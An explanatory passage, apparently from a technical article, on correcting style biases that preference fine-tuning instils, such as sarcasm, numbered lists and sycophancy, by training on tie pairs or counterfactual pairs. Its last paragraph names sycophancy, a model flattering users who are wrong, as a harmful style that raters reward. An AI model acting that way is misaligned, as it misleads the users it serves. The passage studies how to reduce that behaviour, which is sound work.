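| Known style that should have no influence | Ties, chosen by margin | Edits that also change the quality |
| Known style that the model should avoid | Counterfactual pairs | Overcorrection |
| Unknown style | Best-of-N² pairing or contrastive revision | The reward model's or reviser's own tastes |
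| Harmless style that raters like | None, or feature preservation if training has several rounds | Keeping a bias that was already in the labels |
| Harmful style that raters like | Ties, then counterfactual pairs if needed | Lower ratings from users |

If preference fine-tuning has made a model sarcastic, the most direct remedy is to train it on ties, which are pairs of responses labeled equally good. To make the pairs, a judge model can find sarcastic responses in the training data, and another model can remove the sarcasm from a copy of each. People should check a sample of the edits for lost content. After retraining, the developer should count sarcastic responses in the model's own outputs again, because a change in how it ranks supplied responses isn't enough to show that it writes less sarcastically.

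Ties can't make a model less sarcastic than its reference model, at least in the log-linear analysis. Perfect ties would bring the weight on sarcasm to zero, which means no change from the reference model. If the reference model was sarcastic in 10% of its answers, the rate would stay at about 10%. Counterfactual pairs could lower it below that.

When the developer doesn't know which style is causing trouble, it makes sense to keep a clear difference in quality between responses and reduce all other differences. *Selective Tie Learning* also discusses RRM, a 2025 method from Liu and colleagues that makes ties without requiring the developer to name a style. It takes two responses written for other prompts and treats them as equally preferred for the current one. But such responses usually differ in content as well as style, so the theory behind tie selection doesn't cover them. The feature-discovery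 method that Movva and colleagues use on preference data may reveal the style, which would allow a more targeted remedy.

If raters like a harmless style, such as numbered lists, training against it makes the reward model agree with them less often, as the results on structure show. For a harmful style such as sycophancy, the rise in disagreement that Bharadwaj and colleagues report could be acceptable or even intended. Agreement with raters is then the wrong test, and the developer should measure whether the model still corrects mistaken users.
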